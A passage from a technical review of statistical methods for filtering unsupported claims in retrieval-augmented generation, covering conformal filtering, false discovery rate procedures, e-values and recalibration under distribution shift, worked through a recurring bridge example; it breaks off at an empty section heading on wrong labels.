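This score takes little extra computation because the retriever already works with embeddings, but it measures relevance more than support. Like plain embedding similarity, it can pass a claim that a document contradicts. It can also remove true claims. One test question was how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The claim that no exact waiting time is specified scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target, so the filter removed it. Feng and colleagues count this as a benefit because they consider the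 claim irrelevant to the question, but it might be relevant to someone deciding how long to wait.

GPT-4o, rather than a person, labels the calibration claims after reading the question, a reference answer and the retrieved documents. (A new question needs no reference answer, because the system only has to compute scores.) This saves a lot of work, but the guarantee applies to GPT-4o's labels and carries over to actual support only as far as those labels are correct. If GPT-4o accepts too many unsupported claims, the recorded values and the threshold will be too low. GPT-4o could also accept a claim that the reference answer supports but the retrieved documents do not, which makes it unclear whether the guarantee covers support from the documents alone.

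Feng and colleagues tested Conformal-RAG on three sets of questions about Wikipedia topics (FActScore, PopQA and HotpotQA) and one set of medical questions (MedLFQA). GPT-4o wrote the answers. The main baseline, Conformal-LLM, uses Mohri and Hashimoto's method without retrieval and scores claims by the model's own confidence. Both methods met their factuality targets on average, but Conformal-RAG kept far more text. At a target of 85% on FActScore, it removed 8.9% of claims, compared with 86.8% for the baseline.

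The paper's headline result is that Conformal-RAG keeps up to 60% more claims. It is not clear how the researchers calculated this, because the FActScore example is already a difference of 78 percentage points. The comparison also changes both the score and whether GPT-4o has documents to read. With documents, GPT-4o makes fewer false claims, so there is less to remove whichever score is used. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this effect. At lenient targets, Conformal-RAG could keep nearly every claim, and factuality stayed above the target. Filtering the same RAG answers with each score separately would show how much the new score contributes.

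### The same argument applied to passages and to sets of answers

The rank argument works for anything that can be reduced to one number per calibration example, and researchers have applied it to other parts of a RAG system. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, use it to choose which passages the generator reads. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) use it to collect evidence for and against a finished claim. The oldest of these methods, from *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023), returns several candidate answers to one question. All three offer a probability of at least 1 − α, but of different events:

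| Method | What it returns | What has probability at least 1 − α |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal filtering | An answer with some claims removed | Every kept claim is supported |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | A shorter list of passages for the generator | A relevant passage that the retriever found stays on the list |
| Jenkins and Cardei | Two sets of passages, for and against a claim | Each set contains at least one valid passage, if the retriever found one |
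| Li and colleagues | A set of answers | At least one answer is correct |

Lowering α makes a claim filter remove more, to avoid keeping unsupported claims, but makes a passage selector keep more, to avoid losing relevant passages. Chakraborty and colleagues split the retrieved documents into snippets of about 500 characters, score each for relevance using either embedding similarity or GPT-4o ratings, and set the threshold from the scores of the relevant snippets in the calibration set. A fixed similarity cut-off doesn't control the share of relevant snippets kept. On NeuCLIR, one of their two test collections, a cut-off of 0.5 kept 76% of relevant snippets on average, with wide variation between questions.

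The selector removed between 22% and 58% of the NeuCLIR text, depending on α and the score. The researchers compared the generated answers with facts that human assessors had listed. The answers' F1 score was 0.69 without selection, and with embedding scores it was 0.72 at α = 0.05, 0.70 at 0.10 and 0.68 at 0.20. Removing some irrelevant text helped slightly, and removing over half of the text barely changed the score. But Llama 3.3 70B both decided which snippets were relevant and wrote the answers, so the labels may favour text that suits this model.

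The guarantee covers only the selected passages, not the claims the generator writes from them. In the Tarnwick example, a perfect selector would have given the generator all three passages, and the generator could still have added Edmund Varley. A system can use both passage selection and claim filtering, but it should calibrate the claim filter with the selector already in place, because the generator's answers depend on the passages it reads.

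Jenkins and Cardei's method works on claims after generation and suits a system in which people review the evidence. One example claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. Two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph give 40,625 and 40,627. The method puts the first in the supporting set and the second in the refuting set, and the reviewer sees both. Since each set can fail with probability α, the method only guarantees that both contain valid evidence with probability at least 1 − 2α. At α = 0.05, both sets contained valid evidence for 92.1% of test claims that had evidence on both sides, above the guaranteed 90%.

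The method also gives a verdict on each claim, but the guarantee does not cover these verdicts. It also does not cover claims for which the retriever found no valid passage, such as the claim about Edmund Varley. For such a claim, the method might return two empty sets, or it might list as support an irrelevant passage that happened to score well. Conformal filtering does cover these claims, because its calibration set includes unsupported claims of this kind.

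TRAQ divides its error level between the retriever and the generator. With α = 0.10, for example, it could allow each 0.05. It first selects a set of passages that contains the most relevant one with probability at least 0.95. The generator then writes 30 answers for each passage, and TRAQ groups them by meaning and keeps the groups above a certain size. It sets this threshold so that, for the most relevant passage, a correct answer is kept with probability at least 0.95. The final set combines the answers kept for all the selected passages. The chance that either stage fails is at most the sum of the two error levels, so the final set contains a correct answer with probability at least 0.90. The division need not be equal, and TRAQ searches for one that gives small sets. This search made the sets 16.2% smaller on average at the stricter targets.

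The sets are still large, averaging between 6 and 13 different answers at a 90% target with GPT-3.5, depending on the dataset. When the question was who starred in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, TRAQ returned the correct answer, James Mason, along with Lady Gaga, Danny Kaye, Sid Luft and Judy Garland herself. A set like this is useful to someone who can recognise the right name or look up each candidate, but a reader who wants a single answer still has to choose one. The guarantee also assumes that the right passage is among the top 20 and that the generator can produce a correct answer in 30 attempts. Li and colleagues tested only on questions that met both conditions.

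## Limiting the share of unsupported claims among those kept

Conformal filtering counts a response as a failure if even one unsupported claim remains. A reader who can tolerate a few such claims may prefer a limit on the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of unsupported claims among those kept. Statisticians have long had methods for limiting the FDR, because a scientist who tests thousands of genes at once can usually accept some false leads in exchange for more true ones. A RAG system can use these methods by treating each claim as a separate test.

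### From scores to p-values

The hypothesis under test is that the claim is unsupported. The system keeps the claim only if its score would be surprisingly high for an unsupported one. A p-value measures how surprising the score is, and a smaller p-value is stronger evidence of support. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study p-values that come from comparing a new case with a calibration set. For a claim *c*, the formula becomes

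*p*(*c*) = (1 + number of unsupported calibration claims that score at least as high as *c*) / (*n*₀ + 1)

where *n*₀ is the number of unsupported claims in the calibration set. By the same rank argument as in conformal filtering, if *c* is unsupported and exchangeable with the *n*₀ calibration claims, the chance that this conformal p-value is *t* or less is at most *t*.

Suppose the Tarnwick team has labelled 99 unsupported claims. None of them scores as high as the claim about the opening date (0.96), so that claim gets a p-value of 1/100, or 0.01. Two score at least as high as the claim about the arches (0.91), so that claim gets 3/100, or 0.03. The engineer claim gets 0.05, the ferry claim 0.20 and the flood claim 0.64.

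The choice of hypothesis determines which mistake the method limits. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, test the opposite hypothesis, that a model is unlikely to hallucinate on a given prompt. They compute several uncertainty scores for the prompt, turn each into a p-value and combine the p-values. This limits how often the detector wrongly flags a prompt on which the model is unlikely to hallucinate, but not how many prompts it misses where hallucination is likely.

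A filter that keeps every claim with a p-value of 0.10 or less can catch 90% of unsupported claims and still leave many among those it keeps. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses essentially this rule for citations and proves that it catches a new unsupported citation with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the p-value cutoff. Suppose a filter catches 90% of unsupported claims and passes 90% of supported ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it keeps 10 of those and 810 supported ones, so about 1% of the kept claims are unsupported. If 800 of the 1,000 are unsupported, it keeps 80 of those and 180 supported ones, and the share rises to 31%.

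Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, tested ordinary conformal prediction on data on potential HIV drugs, of which only 3% were active. When they selected every molecule it labelled active with 90% confidence, about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. Even at 99% confidence, more than 35% were inactive.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli procedures

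The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure takes account of how many claims pass. For *m* claims and an error level α, it has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the *k*th smallest p-value a limit of α*k*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Keep the *k* claims with the smallest p-values, or none if no p-value is within its limit.

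The Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) procedure has the same steps but divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. For five claims this sum is 2.28. At α = 0.10, the limits for the Tarnwick answer are:

| Claim | p-value | BH limit | BY limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening date | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| 2. Five arches | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.018 |
| 3. Engineer (unsupported) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.026 |
| 4. Ferry | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.035 |
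| 5. Flood (unsupported) | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.044 |

BH keeps three claims, including the unsupported one about the engineer. BY keeps none. (Because step 3 looks for the largest *k*, a claim can survive even if it misses its own limit. If the arches claim had a p-value of 0.05, it would be above 0.04, but BH would still keep it because the third p-value is within its limit.)

The limits come from an estimate of the unsupported share. If all *m* claims were unsupported, about *m* × *t* of them would have p-values of *t* or less. When *k* claims pass a cut-off of *t*, the estimated share is therefore *m* × *t* / *k*. Three of the five claims pass a cut-off of 0.05, so the estimate is 5 × 0.05 / 3, or 8.3%. Raising the cut-off to 0.20 to include the ferry claim would increase the estimate to 5 × 0.20 / 4, or 25%. BH keeps as many claims as it can while the estimate stays at or below α.

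The estimate is usually too high, because some of the claims are supported. Bates and colleagues prove that BH keeps the FDR at or below π₀α, where α is the target and π₀ is the proportion of cases in which the null hypothesis is true, which here means the proportion of claims that are unsupported. If 40% of claims are unsupported, a 10% target gives an FDR of at most 4%, and the filter removes more claims than it needs to.

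One version of Jin and Candès's method recovers some of that loss. It still counts only the unsupported calibration claims that score at least as high as the new claim, but divides by the number of all labelled claims plus one. If the 99 unsupported claims came from a set of 299, the Tarnwick p-values would fall to 0.003, 0.010, 0.017, 0.067 and 0.213. BH would then keep the ferry claim too, since 0.067 is below 0.08. But this version requires new answers to contain the same mix of supported and unsupported claims as the calibration set, while the original formula only requires the unsupported claims in both to be alike.

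### What a 10% false discovery rate allows

A third of the claims that BH keeps in the Tarnwick answer are unsupported, although α is 0.10. This does not violate the guarantee, because the FDR is an average. If BH runs separately on each response, a 10% FDR could mean that one response in ten contains only unsupported claims and the other nine contain none.

As with conformal filtering, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues show that with 100 calibration examples, a p-value cut-off of 0.10, which should pass 10% of null cases, has a non-negligible chance of passing more than 15% of them. With 1,600 examples, it is very unlikely to pass more than even 12%. They also describe ways to enlarge the p-values so that they are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. In the Tarnwick example, one such adjustment would raise the smallest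 possible p-value from 0.01 to about 0.045, and BH would keep no claims.

BY controls the FDR under any dependence between the p-values, but it is much stricter than BH. With 99 unsupported calibration claims, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which is above BY's limit of 0.009 for a single claim, so BY could not have kept the opening date by itself, however high it scored. Keeping that claim would have required an α of at least 0.115, and keeping the same three claims as BH would have required about 0.19.

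The gap between BY and BH widens as answers get longer. For an answer with 25 claims, BY's limits are 3.8 times stricter than BH's. At α = 0.10, BH needs at least 249 unsupported calibration claims before it can keep just one claim from such an answer, and BY needs 953. If a tenth of a system's claims are unsupported, a team using BY would have to label more than 9,000 claims to find that many.

### CiteGuard

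*CiteGuard*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies these procedures to RAG. It converts scores for claim and evidence into p-values for the hypothesis "unsupported", then uses BH or BY to decide which claims to keep, with their citations. Its abstract reports results on Natural Questions and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Without the filter, 28% to 31% of accepted claims were unsupported. At α = 0.10, CiteGuard cut this to below 10% and kept 86% to 92% of the supported claims. (The lay summary gives the filtered rate as "about 10%".)

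CiteGuard's results are plausible because they need only a somewhat better verifier than GauntletScore, or easier claims than those in LLM-AggreFact. If 300 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, keeping 90% of the supported ones leaves 630. For 10% of the kept claims to be unsupported, the filter can let through 70 unsupported claims, so it has to catch about 77% of them. On LLM-AggreFact, GauntletScore catches about the same proportion while keeping 82% of supported claims.

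The abstract does not specify the verifier, the generator, the number of labelled claims, or whether the reported results come from BH or BY. It also does not say whether the researchers averaged the rate over responses or pooled the claims. It does not compare CiteGuard with a fixed threshold chosen on the same labelled data, so it is unclear how much the p-values add to the verifier.

Using FEVER limits what the results show about RAG. People wrote its claims, mostly by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and each claim stands alone. A RAG system's claims come in groups, written by one model from the same few passages, and its errors may be quite different from those that people invent. The lay summary also describes the error level as the maximum acceptable fraction of unreliable sentences, but FDR control limits only the average fraction.

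(A citation tool with the same name is a different work. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard*, use retrieval to check which papers a scientific text should cite.)

### Claims from one answer are not independent

BH controls the FDR if the p-values are independent. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it also controls the FDR under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, learning that one unsupported claim has a high p-value must not make high p-values less likely for the other claims.

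Conformal p-values are never independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set contains many high-scoring unsupported claims, every new p-value goes up. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is of a harmless, positive kind. It is also weak. With *n* calibration claims, the p-values of two claims for which the hypothesis is true have a correlation of 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.01 when *n* is 99.

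However, their proof assumes that the new cases are independent, which is unlikely to hold for claims from a single answer. If the generator misreads the council notice about the Tarnwick flood, it may write three wrong claims that all repeat the notice's wording, and the verifier may score all three highly. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (Lee and Ren, 2025) studies data grouped in this way and constructs an example in which BH exceeds its target by a wide margin. The example doesn't show how often BH exceeds its target on real answers.

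Grouping also affects the calibration set. If 99 unsupported claims come from ten bad answers, they contain much less information than 99 claims from separate answers. BY does not solve this problem, because it still requires each p-value to be valid by itself. Lee and Ren address it by drawing one claim at random from each calibration group.

E-values can replace p-values to handle the dependence between new claims. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, here that the claim is unsupported, so a large e-value is evidence that the claim is supported. The e-BH procedure sorts the *m* claims from largest to smallest e-value and keeps the top *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*th e-value is at least *m*/(α*k*). This keeps the FDR at or below α under any dependence between the e-values.

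A simplified version for the Tarnwick answer starts with a cut-off fixed in advance, say 0.9. Claims below it get an e-value of 0. If two of the 99 calibration claims score 0.9 or more, each claim above the cut-off gets (99 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 33.3. Two Tarnwick claims qualify, and to keep two of five at α = 0.10, e-BH requires e-values of at least 5/(0.10 × 2), or 25. It therefore keeps the opening date and the arches, both supported, whereas BY kept nothing. But a poor cut-off can make e-BH remove every claim. With a cut-off of 0.7, nineteen calibration claims qualify and the e-values fall to 5, below the 12.5 needed to keep four claims.

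Lee and Ren compute the cut-off for each new group from the scores in the other new groups, so a claim cannot affect its own cut-off. Their version that draws one calibration claim per group usually keeps more claims, but its results depend on which claims are drawn. Another version averages over every claim in each group, so its results are more stable, but it finds somewhat fewer supported claims.

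Both versions assume that a group's size is unrelated to its contents. Real answers may violate this assumption, since a model that pads a long answer might also make more things up. Lee and Ren tested their methods on simulations and two real-world applications outside RAG, so it is unknown how well the methods would work on generated claims.

### One response at a time, or a whole batch

A system can run BH separately on each response or on a pool of claims from many responses. In a pool, whether BH keeps a claim depends on other people's questions. Suppose the Tarnwick claims are part of a batch of 500. If 300 claims in the batch have p-values of 0.05 or less, the estimated unsupported share at that cut-off is 500 × 0.05 / 300, or 8.3%, and BH keeps the engineer claim. If only 200 do, the estimate is 12.5%, so BH has to use a different cut-off and might remove the engineer claim, even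 though the Tarnwick answer hasn't changed.

Pooling suits a team that extracts claims from thousands of documents overnight, but a chatbot has to answer each question as it arrives and has no batch to pool. Running the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure on each response separately avoids this problem, but the limits are coarse when a response contains few claims.

### Setting a threshold from the share in each response

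Another approach chooses a single score threshold by measuring the share of kept claims that are unsupported in a set of labelled responses. Each response counts as one data point, so the claims within it can depend on each other in any way. This removes the main difficulty with the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure.

Conformal risk control does this for the average of any loss between 0 and 1. If *R*(*t*) is the average loss over *n* calibration responses at threshold *t*, it chooses the most lenient *t* for which

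(*n* × *R*(*t*) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Conformal risk control, in its standard form, requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. A loss that records whether a response contains any unsupported claim meets this requirement, and it gives essentially the same threshold as conformal filtering. The share of unsupported claims doesn't meet it, because removing a supported claim can raise that share. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) includes this kind of loss in experiments on medical questions, with individual claims labelled as correct or incorrect.

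"Learn then test" works even if the loss sometimes rises as the threshold gets stricter. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses this method to filter claims written by vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For each candidate threshold, it measures the share of non-factual claims in each of 400 calibration responses, counting an empty response as zero. It then averages these shares, adds a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, and picks the most lenient threshold for which the total is at most α.

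For one threshold fixed in advance, the margin is √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of calibration responses and δ is the accepted chance that the calibration set is misleading. With 400 responses and δ = 0.10, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, so a 10% target requires an observed average of 4.6% or less. If the true average at that threshold is above 10%, the chance of approving the threshold is at most δ. BH does not limit the risk from an unlucky calibration set in this way.

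The more thresholds a builder tests, the more likely a bad one is to pass by chance. *IntroConformal* has up to 20,000 candidate thresholds. Dividing δ by that number would increase the margin to 12.4 points, and no threshold could meet a 10% target. A common solution is to test thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ. The search may stop too early, though, because the unsupported share can rise above the target at one threshold and fall below it again at a more lenient one.

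### Withholding whole answers

For short answers, it often makes more sense to accept or withhold the whole answer, which Lee and colleagues call selective generation. Their method returns an answer only if the model's confidence passes a threshold, and it limits the error rate among the answers returned.

Labeling answers requires a test that accepts different wordings of the same fact. The test used here counts an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, so it accepts answers that add other claims. For example, "The bridge opened in 1887, and Edmund Varley designed it" entails "The bridge opened in 1887", so it would pass even if the claim about Varley were unsupported. The test also compares the answer with a reference instead of the retrieved text, so the guarantee covers correctness but not whether the retrieved text supports the answer.

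The method chooses the threshold with an upper confidence bound on the error rate, much as learn then test does. Even with no errors, certifying an error rate of 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29 answered calibration questions at a threshold fixed in advance. To reduce labelling, one version has people label only some of the answers and an entailment model label the rest. A further conformal step limits the labelling errors. In the researchers' tests on Natural Questions, this version met its error target and abstained less than the baselines.

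*C-RAG* computes an upper confidence bound on the risk of a retrieval-augmented model's output, rather than starting from an acceptable error rate and searching for a threshold, as a filter does. It also examines when retrieval lowers that risk. The bound would help a builder decide whether a system is good enough to deploy, but it does not identify which claim in the Tarnwick answer to remove.

### Choosing the error level after seeing the scores

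Most of these guarantees require the user to fix α before looking at the data. In *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) give an example of why people break this rule. A user sets α to 0.10 and keeps two steps of a mathematical solution. The same steps would have been kept at 0.01, so the user is tempted to report the stricter level.

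Choosing the error level after seeing the p-value invalidates the guarantee. Suppose a user always reports an unsupported claim's own p-value as the error level. With 99 calibration claims, the p-value is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Keeping the claim is an error every time, so the ratio of errors to the reported level averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. If the guarantee held, this average would be at most 1.

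Dhillon and colleagues use e-values to keep that average at or below 1 for any choice of α. Their e-score is the reciprocal of an e-value, so lower is better, and the user keeps outputs that score at or below α. They tested it on solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts had marked the earliest wrong step. When α depended on the scores, p-values led to more errors than the chosen levels allowed. E-scores kept errors at or near those levels but could leave out more correct steps. The guarantee concerns whether any incorrect output is kept, so it is closer to conformal filtering than to FDR control.

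*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) offers a similar choice for the FDR. Its method gives each candidate an e-value, which is essentially the candidate's score divided by the average score in the calibration set. For every possible number kept, *k*, it estimates the unsupported share as *m*/(*k* × *e*₍ₖ₎), capped at 100%, where *m* is the total number of candidates and *e*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*th largest e-value. The user then picks the most useful combination of number kept and estimated error.

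For the Tarnwick answer, suppose the team first converts each verifier score *s* to odds, *s*/(1 − *s*), and the odds of the 99 unsupported calibration claims add up to 150. The user would see the first three columns of this table:

| Claims kept | Smallest e-value kept | Estimated unsupported share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 36% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 49% | 33% |
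| 4 | 1.5 | 82% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 100% | 40% |

BH's estimate for three claims was 8.3%, so the freedom to choose late makes the estimate much higher here. The size of the increase depends on the score. With the fixed cut-off of 0.9 from the earlier example, the estimate for two claims would be 5/(2 × 33.3), or 7.5%.

Zhu and Simeone prove that the ratio of the true share to the estimate averages at most 1. It follows only approximately that the average estimate is at least the FDR, and any single estimate can still be too low. Their real-data tests used job placements, molecules and sensor readings, where each candidate is a separate case. The proof requires calibration and new cases to be exchangeable, so a team applying it to claims from the same answer would still have to account for how those claims are grouped.

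## What the guarantees assume, and what happens when it fails

The 90% guarantee of conformal filtering at α = 0.10 holds only if the calibration responses are exchangeable with the new one and their labels are correct. Even then, it holds only on average across questions and calibration sets. In practice, users ask about new topics, companies update their models, and the labels often come from a language model.

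### When the model or the errors change

Suppose the Tarnwick team set its threshold of 0.88 using a generator that wrote an unsupported claim scoring above 0.88 in one response out of ten. If a new generator does so in one out of four, only 75% of responses will be fully supported at the same threshold. Users would have no way to notice, because the system would still state a 90% target.

Chen and colleagues tested a change of this kind on three small open-weight models, which wrote biographies and answered mathematics and search questions. They set the threshold using either 50 examples produced by the same model or 50 GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of responses free of false claims often fell below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Filtering with some entailment scores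 still met the target on answers from Qwen3-4B, but only by removing many more true claims, and it did worse on answers from Llama 3.2 3B.

The comparison changed more than the generator. GPT-4 had answered from memory and people had labelled its claims, whereas the small models had a reference text and GPT-5 nano labelled their claims. But a team that borrows someone else's calibration set would introduce the same differences. Chen and colleagues conclude that calibration data must come from the generator and scorer that the system will use. *IntroConformal* adds that fine-tuning a model or moving to a new version also calls for recalibration.

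A second test kept the models the same and changed the errors. The researchers used GPT-5 nano to rewrite 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer as mistakes that the original model might plausibly make, and left the calibration set unchanged. They used a further prompt to check whether each new claim could pass as the original model's own, and generated another if it could not. The share of responses free of false claims dropped sharply as the replacement rate rose. In mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%, probably because changing one number is enough to make a convincing false claim.

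The drop is steep because the filter is less likely to remove every false claim when there are more of them. In an answer with 20 true claims, the three rates give 2, 5 and 10 false ones. If the filter removes each false claim with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it removes all of them 90%, 77% and 60% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then put rewritten claims into the calibration set too. When 25% of the true claims in the test answers were replaced, replacing 10% in the calibration set still left the results below target. Replacing 25% brought them back to target, and replacing 50% made the filter stricter than necessary. But many more answers came back empty, because the scores could not separate the rewritten claims from the true ones. Few real systems would face so many errors designed to fool them. In practice, a team does not know the rate in advance, and if it guesses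 too low, the results will miss the target.

### Reweighting the calibration set

If the mix of questions changes gradually, a system can give more weight to the calibration responses that resemble current ones. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoFact*, build on this idea. Let *r*(*z*) be the ratio between how common a question and its response *z* are now and how common they were at calibration. Calibration response *i* gets the weight

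*w*ᵢ = *r*(*z*ᵢ) / (*r*(*z*₁) + … + *r*(*z*ₙ) + *r*(*z*ₙ₊₁))

where *z*ₙ₊₁ is the new question and response. The threshold is the smallest recorded value at which the weights of all values up to and including it add up to at least 1 − α. When every ratio is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Suppose four of the 19 responses in the Tarnwick calibration set answered questions about people, and two of those four have the largest recorded values in the set, 0.88 and 0.97. The share of questions about people then doubles from 4/19 to 8/19. Each of the four responses has a ratio of 2, and each of the other 15 has a ratio of 11/15, as does the new question about the bridge. The ratios add up to 8 + 11 + 0.73 = 19.73, and 90% of that is 17.76. The 18 responses with values up to 0.88 have ratios that add up to only 17, so the threshold rises from 0.88 to 0.97, and the filter removes the whole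 Tarnwick answer.

In practice the ratios are unknown, so CoFact estimates them with a logistic model that compares incoming prompts and responses with those in the calibration set. This requires no new labels. CoFact runs several copies of the model over time windows of different lengths and relies most on the copies that have recently done best.

Hu and colleagues tested CoFact with a target of 90% of responses free of false claims, varying the mix of questions in four ways over 2,000 steps. On medical questions, CoFact reached 89% to 90%, compared with 81% to 83% for a single fixed threshold, but it kept about 72% of the claims, while the fixed threshold kept 91%. On biographies, CoFact reached about 90% and the fixed threshold about 88%, and they kept similar numbers of claims. Hu and colleagues also used real chatbot prompts in the order people had sent them, with the first half for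 calibration and the second for testing. CoFact fell short of the target for the first 50 steps and came close to it after about 150, while the fixed threshold stayed below it.

The proof covers only the average error rate over time, so a month with few errors can offset a month with many. It also assumes that every kind of response the system now produces had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. A new generator can violate this assumption by producing responses that the old one almost never would have, and reweighting the old responses cannot make up for the missing kinds.

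The proof also assumes that the same question and response would still get the same labels. In RAG, however, support depends on the retrieved text, which CoFact leaves out of its comparison. If the Tarnwick council took down its notice about the flood, the claim that the flood damaged two arches would lose its support, even though the question and response were the same. A RAG version of CoFact would have to compare the retrieved passages too.

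### When the average hides a weak group

Suppose 80% of a system's questions are easy, and the filter succeeds on 97.5% of those but only 60% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. A 90% guarantee holds, but someone who asks only hard questions gets an answer with an unsupported claim 40% of the time.

Real data show a milder version of this pattern. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a single threshold with an 80% target to medical answers. The filter met the target on average, but its success rate was 84% for answers with a low risk of false claims and 73% for those with a high risk. On biographies, it was 85% for people whose Wikipedia pages had many views and 74% for people whose pages had few. Cherian and colleagues had already found that the success rate varied with page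 views in 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Ideally the 90% would hold for each question separately, but no useful method can achieve this without further assumptions about the data. Most questions reach a system only once, so the calibration set contains no other response to the same question. For any new question, the generator might always invent a claim that the verifier scores at 0.99, and the calibration data would not reveal it. A filter with a guarantee for each question would therefore have to remove nearly everything. Cherian and colleagues cite proofs of the general result for conformal prediction and aim for guarantees within groups of questions instead.

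The simplest way to get such a guarantee is to calibrate each group separately. Of the 19 responses in the Tarnwick set, 15 are not about people, and their largest recorded value is 0.81. At α = 0.10 the rule takes the 15th of these 15 values, so the threshold for the question about the bridge falls from 0.88 to 0.81, and the filter keeps the unsupported claim about the engineer. For questions about people, the rule would take the fifth value, but there are only four. The filter therefore returns nothing for these questions until the team has labelled at least nine responses about people.

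Cherian and colleagues use a regression to predict the threshold from features of the question and response. This lets groups overlap, so a question can belong to both a medical topic and a source of questions. At α = 0.10, the regression penalizes a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which places the prediction above about 90% of the recorded values. If the features include an indicator for each group, the 90% holds within every group. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also lets the threshold depend on the prompt, but it returns a set of answers, at least one of which should be correct.

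A group-wise guarantee still holds when the chosen groups become more or less common, but it can fail when the data within a group changes. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the method of Cherian and colleagues was too strict on medical questions, where 94% to 95% of responses were free of false claims but only 36% to 40% of claims were kept. On biographies it was far too lenient, and only 72% to 73% of responses were free of false claims.

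### Better scores and variable guarantees

Stricter thresholds for difficult groups remove more text unless the score improves. Cherian and colleagues combined scores, weighting each to keep as many claims as possible after filtering, and raised claim retention on medical questions from 24% to 39%. A computer usually finds such weights by making small changes and moving in the direction that improves the result, but each claim is either kept or removed, so most small changes have no effect. The researchers therefore replaced this yes-or-no outcome with a smooth curve. They also derived a formula for how the threshold changes with the weights. The guarantee remains valid because they learned the weights on 1,421 questions and calibrated on others.

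Their other remedy varies the guarantee from question to question. A model estimates the highest probability of success that would still let the filter keep at least 70% of an answer's claims, and the system states this probability with the answer. For the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. They are calibrated overall and within each chosen group. Readers can decide whether the stated probability is high enough for their purpose, but a hospital that requires 90% could not use any of these answers.

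Noh and colleagues object to variable error levels for this reason, and their method, MACI, keeps the level fixed. It sorts the claims by score and multiplies the scores from the highest down, keeping claims as long as the product stays at or above a threshold. A small randomised step at the boundary avoids unnecessary strictness. For the Tarnwick answer, the products are 0.96, 0.87, 0.73, 0.51 and 0.18. The order of the claims stays the same, but the result also depends on the length of the answer. If ten claims each score 0.95, a threshold of 0.9 on each score keeps all ten, while a threshold of 0.7 on the product keeps only six.

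MACI calibrates a separate threshold for each group and takes its scores from three large open-weight models. It weights the models so that few false claims pass while most true ones do. With a 90% target, the results were:

| Method | Medical: no false claim | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: no false claim | Biographies: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | 90% | 2% | 90% | 1% |
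| Cherian and colleagues | 90% | 31% | 89% | 11% |
| MACI | 90% | 50% | 90% | 25% |

MACI's success rate was between 89% and 91% in every group of medical questions. In a separate comparison on biographies, Noh and colleagues let the method of Cherian and colleagues vary its error level so that it kept about as much text as MACI. That method kept 26% of claims with a success rate of 72%, while MACI kept 28% with a success rate of 90%.

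The size of MACI's advantage is uncertain. Cherian and colleagues kept 24% of claims on the same collection of medical questions before they improved the score, so a baseline that keeps 2% looks unusually weak. On a third dataset, of expert-written questions, MACI kept 15% of claims overall and the single threshold kept 13%. Part of the gain also comes from using three scoring models, since claim retention was higher with three models than with one. These models score each claim from the prompt alone, so a RAG system would need to give them the retrieved text.

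MACI also needs exchangeability within each group. When Noh and colleagues calibrated it on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones, the success rate fell to between 82% and 88%, depending on the group. Reweighting the calibration set raised it to between 89% and 94%. Claim retention in the medium-risk group fell from 55% to 27%, although the researchers describe retention as comparable.

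### When the labels are wrong

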